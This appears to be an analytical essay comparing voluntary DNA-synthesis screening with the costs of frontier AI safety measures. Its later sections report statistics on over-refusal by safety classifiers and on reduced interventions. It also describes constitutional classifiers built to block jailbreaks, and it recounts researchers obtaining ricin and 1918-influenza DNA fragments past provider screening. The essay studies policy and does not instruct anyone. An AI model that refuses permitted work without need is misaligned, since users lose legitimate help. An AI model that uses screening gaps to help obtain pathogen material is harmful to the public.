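More recent evidence is better, but government created much of the demand. The US screening framework of 2024 required federally funded life-science organisations to buy synthetic DNA only from manufacturers that comply with it, and Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* passes this requirement on to customers. The Sentinel Bio staff who wrote the IFP guide spoke to a German provider that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The provider would have lost sales by ignoring the US rule, even though the rule did not apply to it directly.

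Customers can reward screening only if they know which providers screen. IFP opposes publishing a list of those providers because an attacker could use it to find the ones that don't screen. The more secret this information is, the less customers can reward the providers that do.

### Getting ahead of regulation

In December 2006, a US federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the government require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. The White House set up a working group in June 2007. The companies then had good reason to expect rules and some incentive to show that rules were unnecessary.

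The working group rejected binding rules, partly because it feared they would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. It decided to try voluntary guidelines for a few years and see how well they worked. Companies still faced the threat of a law, since poor compliance would have strengthened the case for one. Those that already screened could also hope to influence the guidelines, and HHS did write its guidance around their existing protocols. In their founding statement, the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said they aimed "to support government efforts".

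Other industries seem to have behaved similarly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that self-governance is more likely when the risk is salient, the field is small and government looks ready to act. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper rests on only six cases, which its author describes as rare.

Not every company wanted to keep the law away. A group of German companies that finished its own screening code in 2009 expected legislation to complement the code once the field had matured, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*. Fear of regulation also has the same weakness as shared reputation, because a harsh law would fall on every provider and each one could leave it to the others to prevent it.

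### The founders' convictions

Blue Heron is the best evidence that some people screened because they thought they should. The company opened in 2001 and at first checked only its customers. After the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters, years before HHS issued guidance, it began to check sequences as well and let Craic test Blackwatch on its orders.

Blue Heron's own experience gave it no reason to continue screening. By 2010 its software had flagged many sequences from pathogens, but its reviewers had never found a customer with malicious intent. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. Staff reviewed the order, concluded it was probably for a vaccine, and filled it.

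Torrance and Kahl found that researchers and companies had proposed many standards for synthetic biology but adopted few of them, and that standards for screening DNA orders were a notable exception. They add that a small group of academic scientists had founded and led many of the field's institutions. In such a small community, a founder who refused to screen might have had to justify it to colleagues.

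However, it is hard to tell whether companies adopted screening out of conviction or prudence. The anthrax letters could have made Blue Heron's managers feel responsible, or worry about what would happen to the company if a terrorist became its customer. According to IRGC's *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012), regulators and technologists probably would not have developed these practices without the outside events that prompted them, and the practices may not transfer easily to other fields.

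### The 2009 dispute over human review

A cheap standard makes all five motives easier to satisfy. In 2009 the industry had to decide how much to spend on screening, and its two largest companies proposed spending less.

The dispute began with five small German companies, among them Entelechon and ATG:biosynthetics, which formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. At a workshop in Munich a year later, they agreed that they should not compete on biosecurity, and they soon circulated a draft code of conduct. Markus Fischer of Entelechon was its chief architect, and Maurer helped formulate it.

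Under the draft, software would compare each order with known pathogens and a human expert would examine any match. Most companies that screened already worked this way. In mid-2009, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany proposed dropping the expert review. Software would instead check orders against a list of sequences that help pathogens cause disease, which the companies would update frequently. Supporters said this would be fast and cheap because nobody would have to pay biologists to work out what a close match did. But the software would miss dangerous sequences that weren't on the list.

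Maurer told Nature (*Keeping Genes Out Of Terrorists' Hands*, 2009) that a company that kept a lower standard could "drag the industry down to a lower level". He was presumably worried that a provider with no experts to pay could undercut the others until they dropped their experts too.

Other companies objected that the proposal was weaker than what they already did, and by September its supporters had backed off. In early November representatives of several companies, including GENEART but not DNA2.0, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to finish the IASB code. Lok reports in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the code required "a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert" to assess every match. GENEART's representative said the company was evaluating the code. GENEART and Blue Heron both said their current practices did not differ much from it, so GENEART's earlier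 proposal was weaker than its own practice.

The five IASB members endorsed the code at once, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon joined them. GENEART and Blue Heron declined. By then they objected that the code left important technical details to an expert group the companies did not control. Later that month they joined DNA2.0 and two others in announcing the IGSC, whose protocol they had drafted in private meetings.

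The protocol also required a human expert to review suspicious sequences. Issues in Science and Technology describes the two standards as remarkably similar, differing mainly in who wrote them. The IASB had let any company take part, while the IGSC was a self-selected group of the largest suppliers. Smaller firms worried that the group would ignore their interests. John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, had predicted at the Cambridge meeting that companies might not all sign the same document, "but it's going to come to the same ...".

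Price competition put pressure on the industry to lower its screening standard in 2009, but the industry resisted. Although the dispute didn't raise the standard, because human review was already common practice, it produced two written commitments to keep human review. The rival groups' public efforts to recruit companies may have helped, because an obviously weaker code would have been embarrassing. The IASB had also planned to reassure sceptical customers by giving compliant companies a seal of approval, certifying them every year, and perhaps sending them fake orders to see whether they caught the dangerous ones.

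When scientists discussed the government's draft guidance at a workshop in January 2010, critics said that its Best Match method, which covers only officially listed pathogens and toxins, was weaker than either industry standard. One participant warned that companies that wanted cheap screening would adopt Best Match and that their competitors would have to follow. HHS kept the method in the final guidance. Yet two years later, some manufacturers' own rules were still stronger than official US policy, according to another version of *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*.

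This is fairly good evidence that the companies would pay something beyond the minimum, but not that they would pay a lot, since they stood to save only the wages of the experts who reviewed a small share of orders.

### Do providers gain anything from screening?

IFP's guide takes a much bleaker view of these motives. It says that screening costs providers something and brings them a "near-zero perceived private benefit", and that they won't screen unless they have to. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so companies consider the risk small. If screening did prevent an attack, nearly all of the benefit would go to the public. If it failed, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA. A company that screens also bears costs that competitors avoid if they don't screen.

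Sentinel Bio funds work on screening and wants governments to require it, so its staff have a reason to emphasise the limits of voluntary measures. Their reasoning still fits the liability calculation above, and it explains well why some providers never started screening. It explains less well why the IGSC companies screened voluntarily, since a benefit of nearly zero would not have justified the expense of expert reviewers.

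Issues in Science and Technology argued the opposite in 2010, saying that DNA screening is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the others cooperate, but everyone ends up worse off if they all cheat. It argued that screening cost so little compared with a provider's other expenses that a company could not gain a useful price advantage by skipping it. It also argued that the black market was too small to support a company that specialised in illicit orders.

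The two accounts are sixteen years apart, and a manual check now costs more relative to the price of DNA than it did in 2010. The older argument shows that a company saved little by refusing to screen, but not that it gained much by screening. Because the saving was small, a modest motive was enough to outweigh it. A provider with a customer like AstraZeneca, or with a founder who remembered the anthrax letters, did not need a precise estimate of its legal risk to decide that a few expert reviews were worth the money.

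### Size and visibility

*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, observes that the American companies that lead in safety also have the largest market shares. One would expect this because a large provider suffers more of the damage from an industry scandal, has more assets for a court to take, and sells more to institutions that care about compliance. It can also spread the cost of expert staff over more orders.

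Large companies may also have supported screening because they benefit when it is expensive for others. Engelhardt and Maurer find that established firms may be able to keep newcomers out by proposing a high standard. This could have been a reason to support the IGSC's protocol, but it does not fit the start of the 2009 dispute, when the two largest suppliers proposed the lower standard and the small German firms wanted the higher one.

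Those German firms are the main counterexample to any explanation based on size. They had small market shares but committed to human review before the large companies did. They may have hoped the seal of approval would help them compete with better-known rivals, or Fischer and his colleagues may simply have believed in human review.

Visibility might explain some of the differences in screening that company size does not. A company that signs a public code invites customers, journalists and officials to hold it to the code. VH Bio had made no reported promise of this kind, and few people outside its market would have heard of it before *The Guardian* named it. But the largest providers were also the best known, so it is unclear whether size or visibility mattered more. Private motives to screen seem to have been weakest at small, obscure companies with few assets that sold cheap DNA to customers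 who never asked about screening.

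## How far voluntary DNA screening has held

The argument's third premise, that the large DNA companies screened voluntarily, is true of the IGSC's founders. But for the DNA record to prove that self-regulation works, screening must also have spread beyond the founders, and it must stop dangerous orders. The evidence for both is much weaker.

### How many companies screen

IGSC members are often said to hold about 80 per cent of the gene synthesis market. That figure began as the founders' own estimate of their capacity in 2009, and RAND notes that many authors have repeated it since but that it remains unverified. The industry has also changed. Of the five companies that RAND says now lead the market, only GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies were among the founders under those names. All five are members, and together they take 45 to 50 per cent of revenue. The consortium has other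 members too, so its share is higher than that, but nobody has shown that it reaches 80 per cent.

IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, has mapped about 1,000 companies in 81 countries that supply synthetic DNA. According to RAND, 69 of them are known to screen, 16 do not, and little is known about the rest. Depending on what the rest do, the share that screens could be anywhere from 7 to 98 per cent. The true share is probably closer to the low end, because a company that pays for screening has some reason to tell its customers.

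The map and the 80 per cent claim also measure different things. IFP estimates that roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA and up to five times as many make short strands. Many companies on the map therefore probably sell only short strands, which the 2010 US guidance did not cover. If all 69 known screeners made gene-length DNA, they would be about a third of the companies worldwide that do.

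Even for genes alone, the share of sales that is screened can be very different from the share of companies that screen. Suppose that 200 companies sell genes, and that the ten largest, which are 5 per cent of the companies, take 80 per cent of the orders and screen every one, while the other 190 don't screen at all. This would protect well against a careless buyer who goes to a well-known supplier, but poorly against someone looking for a supplier that doesn't screen, who would have 190 to choose from.

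IFP's goal is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restated it in November. This goal is a share of companies, whereas the IGSC's old 80 per cent claim was a share of sales. The goal would still be a long way off even if the IGSC held 80 per cent of sales today.

RAND counts around 150 makers of custom DNA and RNA in the European Union. Larger international providers are more likely to have a formal screening process, while smaller ones may make limited or improvised checks. This is roughly what we would expect from each group's costs and motives. The third premise is therefore sound if it is limited to large companies.

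### The 1918 influenza test orders

A company can screen and still ship something dangerous. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by placing orders with 38 providers for DNA fragments that encode either ricin, a plant toxin, or the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Together, the companies supplied enough material to make the complete constructs several times over. The researchers did not build the virus, and used harmless sequences to check that pieces of this kind could be joined. Fleetwood's *'Critical Loophole' in U.S. Biosecurity Rules* reproduces the abstract of their paper in *Nature Communications*.

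Every fragment was legal to sell because US rules on dangerous pathogens cover DNA that can produce a regulated agent as it stands, but not pieces of that DNA. The researchers put much of the blame on the market, which discouraged companies from verifying who the buyer was, asking what the DNA was for, or sharing information with other suppliers.

IFP, apparently referring to the same experiment, says that the methodology was "hotly debated" but does not set out the objections. One possible objection is that the results do not distinguish providers that recognised a piece of an influenza gene and shipped it because the law allowed it from providers that never looked. Influenza is also a common subject of research, so an order for a single fragment is weak evidence of bad intent. The researchers concluded that the government should regulate fragments in the same way as whole agents. The study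 therefore tests the law at least as much as the companies' diligence.

IFP nevertheless thinks the general finding is right, and cites other, unpublished studies. IFP's authors worked with EBRC on one and reviewed evidence from two more, conducted in 2023 and 2024. The secrecy is reasonable because the results would show an attacker which providers are weak. But outsiders can't check the evidence, and the people vouching for it work for a funder that wants screening to be compulsory. IFP also reports that when the 2024 US framework let providers certify their own screening, independent tests found that some who claimed to screen did it badly. It seems fairly safe to conclude that screening quality varies a lot, but not to estimate by how much.

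The system is also weak after a provider finds a suspicious order. Providers told RAND that they could report such orders to contacts in Britain and the United States, but knew of no contact for the EU. They also didn't know what the authorities did with their reports.

### What a provider loses with one order

Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a US company that makes synthetic DNA and screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away a sale, and that a competitor that skips screening may win the order.

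Suppose a laboratory orders a $140 gene from provider A, whose software flags the order. A spends $14 on a manual check and asks the laboratory to describe its project. The laboratory is in a hurry, so it cancels and buys from provider B, which doesn't screen. If both companies have a gross margin of 50 per cent, A loses $70 of gross profit and $14 of staff time, and B gains $70. If the laboratory would have ordered a gene every month but never returns to A, A loses $840 of gross profit a year.

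The laboratory still gets the DNA, so A's check has made nobody safer. If the laboratory later causes a scandal, A's reputation will suffer along with that of B, the free rider.

Such losses could push A to stop screening, but they affect only a small part of its business. If A's software flags one order in a hundred and one in ten of those customers leaves, A loses one order in a thousand. It might lose far more by dropping its checks if it sells to drug companies that insist on them. This probably explains why free riding has done more to stop screening from spreading than to make large companies abandon it. However, RAND warns that the imbalance can eventually weaken the commitment of even those companies that believe in screening.

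### Why partial coverage brings little security

Sentinel Bio staff wrote IFP's guide and worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist, to estimate how much each level of screening coverage improves safety. Their model follows one attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability. Before ordering, the attacker may give up or the police may step in. Otherwise, the attacker picks a provider and gets the DNA if that provider doesn't screen or its screening fails. If the provider stops the order, it may report the attacker. If it doesn't, an attacker who isn't discouraged can try again.

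Partial coverage is weak because attackers can try again, as a simpler calculation shows. Let *c* be the share of providers that screen, and *e* the share of dangerous orders that a screening provider catches. A dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen provider is blocked with probability *c* × *e*. An attacker who can try three times fails only if all three orders are blocked, which has probability (*c* × *e*)³. The table assumes that screening providers catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders.

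| Providers that screen | Chance that one order fails | Chance that three orders all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

Raising coverage from 20 to 50 per cent stops about 8 more attackers in every 100, and raising it from 50 to 80 per cent stops another 28. Similarly, in IFP's fuller model, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage makes almost no difference, and risk starts to fall quickly only once 50 to 60 per cent of providers screen.

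The table is too optimistic in assuming that the attacker doesn't know which providers screen. An attacker who knows can go straight to one that doesn't, and then only full coverage helps. The table also leaves out the chance that the first provider calls the police, which makes it too pessimistic in that respect. The probabilities in IFP's model are partly guesswork, because there is very little experience of real attackers. IFP calls 80 per cent a target and says that nothing special happens at that point.

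IFP supports the case for incomplete coverage with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. But someone who wants to build a pathogen may need only one successful purchase, whereas a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one that leads the police to the whole operation. IFP's own model implies that 20 per cent coverage isn't useful, as it would be if DNA buyers behaved like car thieves.

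If the true share of companies that screen is close to the 7 per cent that can be confirmed from the map, voluntary screening has done little to stop a persistent attacker, though it may have stopped careless ones.

### RAND's comparison of three policies

RAND estimated what the EU would gain from voluntary guidance, from requiring holders of EU research grants to buy from providers that screen, and from a law covering every provider and professional user.

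| Policy | Net benefit in 2036 | Benefit for each €1 of cost | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million | €5 | 1% |
| Condition of funding | €1.1 billion | €7 | 6% |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion | €6 | 35% |

RAND's summary describes the net benefits as annual figures over ten years, but its detailed results show they are for 2036, the final and best year. The ten-year averages are lower, at €780 million a year for the funding condition and €3.5 billion for the law.

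RAND's €193 million figure for the voluntary policy estimates what new EU guidance would add to current practice, which already includes the screening that large companies do. It therefore doesn't measure what the IGSC has achieved. The figure is small because RAND expects few additional companies to respond. RAND based that expectation on interviews, market research and the EU's experience with other voluntary codes, and used it as an input to the model, so the result can't prove that voluntary screening won't spread.

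Most of the estimated benefit comes from preventing another pandemic. RAND assumes a 1 per cent chance in 2027 of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19, rising as the DNA market grows. It based this on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the annual chance at 1.5 per cent. RAND multiplies the chance of such an event by the chance that it would start with a DNA order in the EU, the chance that the policy would stop it, and the harm it would do, including a money value for lost years of healthy life. It assumes that accidents and attacks each account for about half of the risk. About half of the accidental risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, and RAND assumes that screening can't prevent accidents there.

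To allow for uncertainty, RAND ran the model 1,000 times with different values for more than 200 inputs. For the mandatory policy in 2036, the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from a net loss of €800 million to a net gain of €18.3 billion. About 7 per cent of all simulations produced a net loss.

Because the model multiplies these quantities, the benefit is roughly proportional to the assumed chance of a pandemic. At a tenth of RAND's figure, the mandatory policy's benefit in 2036 would drop from €5.5 billion to about €550 million, well below its cost of about €1 billion. The other two policies would also cost more than they saved, but the mandatory one would lose the most money. If RAND has greatly overestimated the danger, its ranking of the policies may therefore be wrong, as well as the amounts.

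Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the study, supports mandatory screening. Any bias towards mandatory screening is more likely to be in the study's estimates of benefits than in its estimates of costs, because the benefits depend on how often rare disasters happen, and there is little experience to check that against.

Even the mandatory policy would let about two thirds of attacks through, mostly because attackers could order from suppliers outside the EU. RAND estimates that wider international adoption would raise the net benefits by about half.

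### Why companies that already pay ask for a law

Gammack observes that DNA providers ask the government to regulate them, which companies don't usually do. The lost order explains much of this. If a law required provider B to ask the laboratory the same questions that provider A asks, the laboratory would gain nothing by switching, and A would keep the sale. Both companies could also raise their prices a little to cover the checks without losing customers to each other.

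Like a high voluntary standard, a law could appeal even to large companies with no interest in safety, because their small competitors may be unable to afford to comply. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, among the problems that US policy must address. Suppose that audits, legal advice and record systems cost every provider $200,000 a year. That would be 0.05 per cent of Twist's 2025 revenue, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $2 million.

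This explanation does not easily fit the whole record, however. The large companies paid for screening for years while their small competitors were free to ignore it. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have waited for the law before spending anything. Support for a law also extends beyond the market leaders to Ansa, which is not among the top five companies on RAND's list.

How much a law would hurt small providers depends on how Congress writes it. Free software and cheaper customer checks make the basic requirements affordable, and a small company could pay an outside service to screen its orders. Hopkins recommends expanding the industry that provides such services. But Gammack also wants independent audits, and screening that predicts what a sequence does rather than only comparing it with known pathogens. These extra requirements would favour companies with more technical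 staff, unless outside services could meet them cheaply.

### The law by December 2026

A May 2025 executive order called for replacing the 2024 US framework, but the new policy arrived 15 months after the deadline. In the meantime, providers could not be sure what standard they had to meet. On 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the existing federal standard would widen on 13 October to cover sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. The government had not yet published the guidance it had promised on how to apply the wider standard.

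Once the new policy of 5 November is fully in force, in October 2027, federal grant holders will have to buy from approved suppliers. NTI lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, through screening that NIST has verified;
- check who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

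NIST will also send test orders to suppliers to see whether they catch the dangerous ones. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rule does not cover machines already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of *Science*'s reporting. In the same article, Drew Endy, now at Stanford, welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

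The policy's main gap is private buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, as NTI notes, and the policy merely encourages it to screen. A supplier that also sells to buyers the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but doesn't have to. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

Under the policy, HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Grant holders need the list to know where they can buy, but IFP opposes this kind of list because attackers could use it too.

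A law could close the gap for private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills have bipartisan support, but neither had become law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. NTI now hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

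California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but prefers a single federal standard, because differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. His company would also have to comply with each state's rules separately.

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act. When RAND wrote its 2026 study, the Act was still under negotiation and its scope and enforcement were unsettled. The UK has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and New Zealand has a bill on screening. ChinaTalk argues that American rules alone would leave a large gap, because about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers are in China. Hopkins is more hopeful that foreign suppliers will screen, even without a treaty, in order to sell to the US market.

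### The June 2026 letter

The open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory came five months before the new US policy. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the Nobel laureate David Baker. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that Twist and Ansa also signed, and that IFP was one of the two organisers.

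The signatories argued that a lack of knowledge has kept most people from making biological weapons, and that AI could reduce that barrier. If more people learn how to make a pathogen, controlling the materials becomes more important. Besides screening, they wanted providers to keep records of what they sold and to whom, so that investigators could trace misused DNA. Tracing would strengthen the weak threat of liability that providers face now.

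The DNA companies that signed the letter were asking for a duty that they would have to pay to meet, while the AI companies were asking for a duty on someone else. ChinaTalk notes that DNA screening is little burden to AI developers, because it falls mainly on synthesis providers. An AI developer also benefits if a DNA company stops an order that the developer's model helped someone design. The letter is good evidence that the AI executives take the biological danger seriously, but it doesn't show much about what they would give up to reduce it.

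## What safety measures cost a frontier AI developer

The argument's fourth premise is that AI safety measures impose product costs in a market where the lead changes quickly. The effect of those costs on a developer depends on how much a model earns while it is on sale and how soon a rival overtakes it. The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public.

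### What AI companies earn, spend and owe

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on chips and data centres. That was up 84 per cent from a year earlier. At that rate, they spend as much as Twist's 2025 revenue about every four hours. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

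Capital spending now takes nearly all the cash that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn from their operations. A Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts their capital spending for the first nine months at $496.7 billion and their operating cash at $498 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft had cash left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months.

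Anthropic is smaller but growing faster. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to the company's filing as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its actual revenue for the first nine months was about $33 billion.

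The figures for OpenAI are much less reliable. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026. The Reuters report is based on one unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is about five years of revenue at the October run rate, and Anthropic owes the money even if its business does poorly. Other totals are higher because they count more kinds of agreement. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion. A *New York Times* tally quoted in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals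 about its soaring revenues* gives $807 billion, which includes deals that depend on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until 2027 and has published no comparable accounts.

Anthropic needs money from investors as well as customers to meet these commitments. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion in total. It planned to raise another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company already had $131 billion on hand. Together these sums would cover a little over half of even the $417 billion.

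Anthropic therefore has a reason to avoid disappointing investors. It raised $105 billion by selling about 7 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At $1.1 trillion, the lowest valuation investors had discussed beforehand according to The Paypers, it would have had to sell almost 10 per cent to raise the same amount. A delay that made its growth look weaker could make the next round of funding more expensive.

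### Testing a model

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes staff, computing power and sometimes outside experts. Most of this is an add-on cost, because the testing doesn't have to delay the release. There seems to be no public figure for what Anthropic or OpenAI spends on this testing. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing give a total of $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but no separate figure for safety.

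Suppose Anthropic employs 1,000 people to test its models, at $1 million each per year including the computing power they use. That would cost $1 billion a year, or 1.2 per cent of its October run rate, which is close to the 0.7 per cent of sales that a DNA provider might spend on checking flagged orders. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be less than 4 per cent of the run rate.

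Testing also takes up a smaller share of a developer's revenue as its sales grow. A developer tests each version of a model before release, however many people will use it, so its sales can rise 14-fold without 14 times as many testers. By contrast, a DNA provider that sells twice as many genes has about twice as many flagged orders to review. The work of monitoring an AI developer's customers for misuse after release does grow with use.

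Besides wages, safety testing takes up researchers' time and can delay a release. Good testers are often researchers who could otherwise be improving the model, and a developer short of such people may find their time harder to spare than their salaries. Some tests also need the finished model, so if nothing else is holding up the release, each extra day of those tests delays it by a day.

### Safeguards that run on every request

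A constitutional classifier is an AI model that checks users' prompts and the main model's answers against written rules about what content is allowed. Anthropic developed these classifiers to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The classifiers make the product more expensive to run because they use computing power, and less useful because they sometimes block legitimate requests.

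*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that its classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, even after the researchers had reduced the overhead by building them from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's consumer service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

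*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper, two-stage design. A very simple check, called a linear probe, monitors every exchange while the model is writing, and a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchanges that the probe flags. DNA providers save money similarly by reserving expensive staff for flagged orders. The researchers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

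| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7%, relative to the model without classifiers | 3.5%, relative to the previous generation of classifiers |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more of sampled conversations | 0.05% of all production requests |

The two computing figures have different baselines. The 2025 figure of 23.7 per cent is relative to the computing needed to run the model, while the 2026 figure probably means that the new system uses 3.5 per cent of the computing the old classifiers used. If those were the classifiers measured in 2025, the overhead is now about 0.8 per cent of the computing needed to run the model. The refusal rates aren't exactly comparable either, since one is an increase and the other a total, but both are small.

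Suppose that half of Anthropic's $8.95 billion was spent on answering customers' requests and that every request passed through the classifiers. An overhead of 23.7 per cent would then have cost about $1.1 billion in six months, more than the company's $693 million operating loss for the period. An overhead of 0.8 per cent would have cost about $37 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue. The one-half share is a guess, but the comparison shows how a year of engineering could turn a serious product cost into a minor one.

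Running a classifier costs more when the developer has no spare chips, because a chip that runs the classifier can't serve customers. Such shortages happen, and Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

Cheap classifiers also have an advantage over manual DNA checks, which take a growing share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. A classifier runs on the same kind of chips as the model it protects, so its cost tends to fall as computing gets cheaper. This matters because the price of processing text has dropped 97 per cent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak.

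Refusals may be the harder cost to reduce. A rate of 0.05 per cent is one request in 2,000, so a person who asks ten questions a day would be refused about twice a year. But businesses increasingly give models long tasks that involve hundreds of requests. If a task takes 500 requests and each has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of refusal, there is about a 22 per cent chance that at least one will be refused. In practice, refusals would be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Most software projects would never trigger the classifier, while a vaccine laboratory might trigger it every day, much as a laboratory that studies pathogens has more of its DNA orders flagged.

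Developers clearly think customers notice when safeguards interrupt their work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, that safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop their tasks. Anthropic advertised that its new models would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer interventions over cybersecurity. These interventions give the user a more restricted response, which is not always an outright refusal.

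Anthropic's percentages don't show why interventions fell. The filters may have become more accurate, which would disrupt customers less without reducing safety, or Anthropic may have made them more lenient. A company under commercial pressure could report either change as an improvement.

### A delay of seven weeks

A developer that holds back a finished model risks losing its lead, because a rival may release a better one in the meantime. The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to measure how long a lead lasts.

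OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the index for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would take the lead, but tests show that it needs a new safeguard, which takes seven weeks to build. If the model would have led for a typical length of time, the delay uses up that whole period, and a rival's model may already be better when it goes on sale.

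The gap between the leading models suggests a similar length of time. In September 2026, the top two models were 2 points apart, according to Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later estimate gives 14. A rival improving at either rate could close the gap in about seven weeks if the leader released nothing new.

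The two calculations agree partly by luck, because one uses the median length of many leads and the other uses the gap on a single date. The conversion from points to weeks is also rough. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. That implies progress of about 24 points a year, and at that rate a 2-point lead lasts only a little over four weeks. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a month or two."

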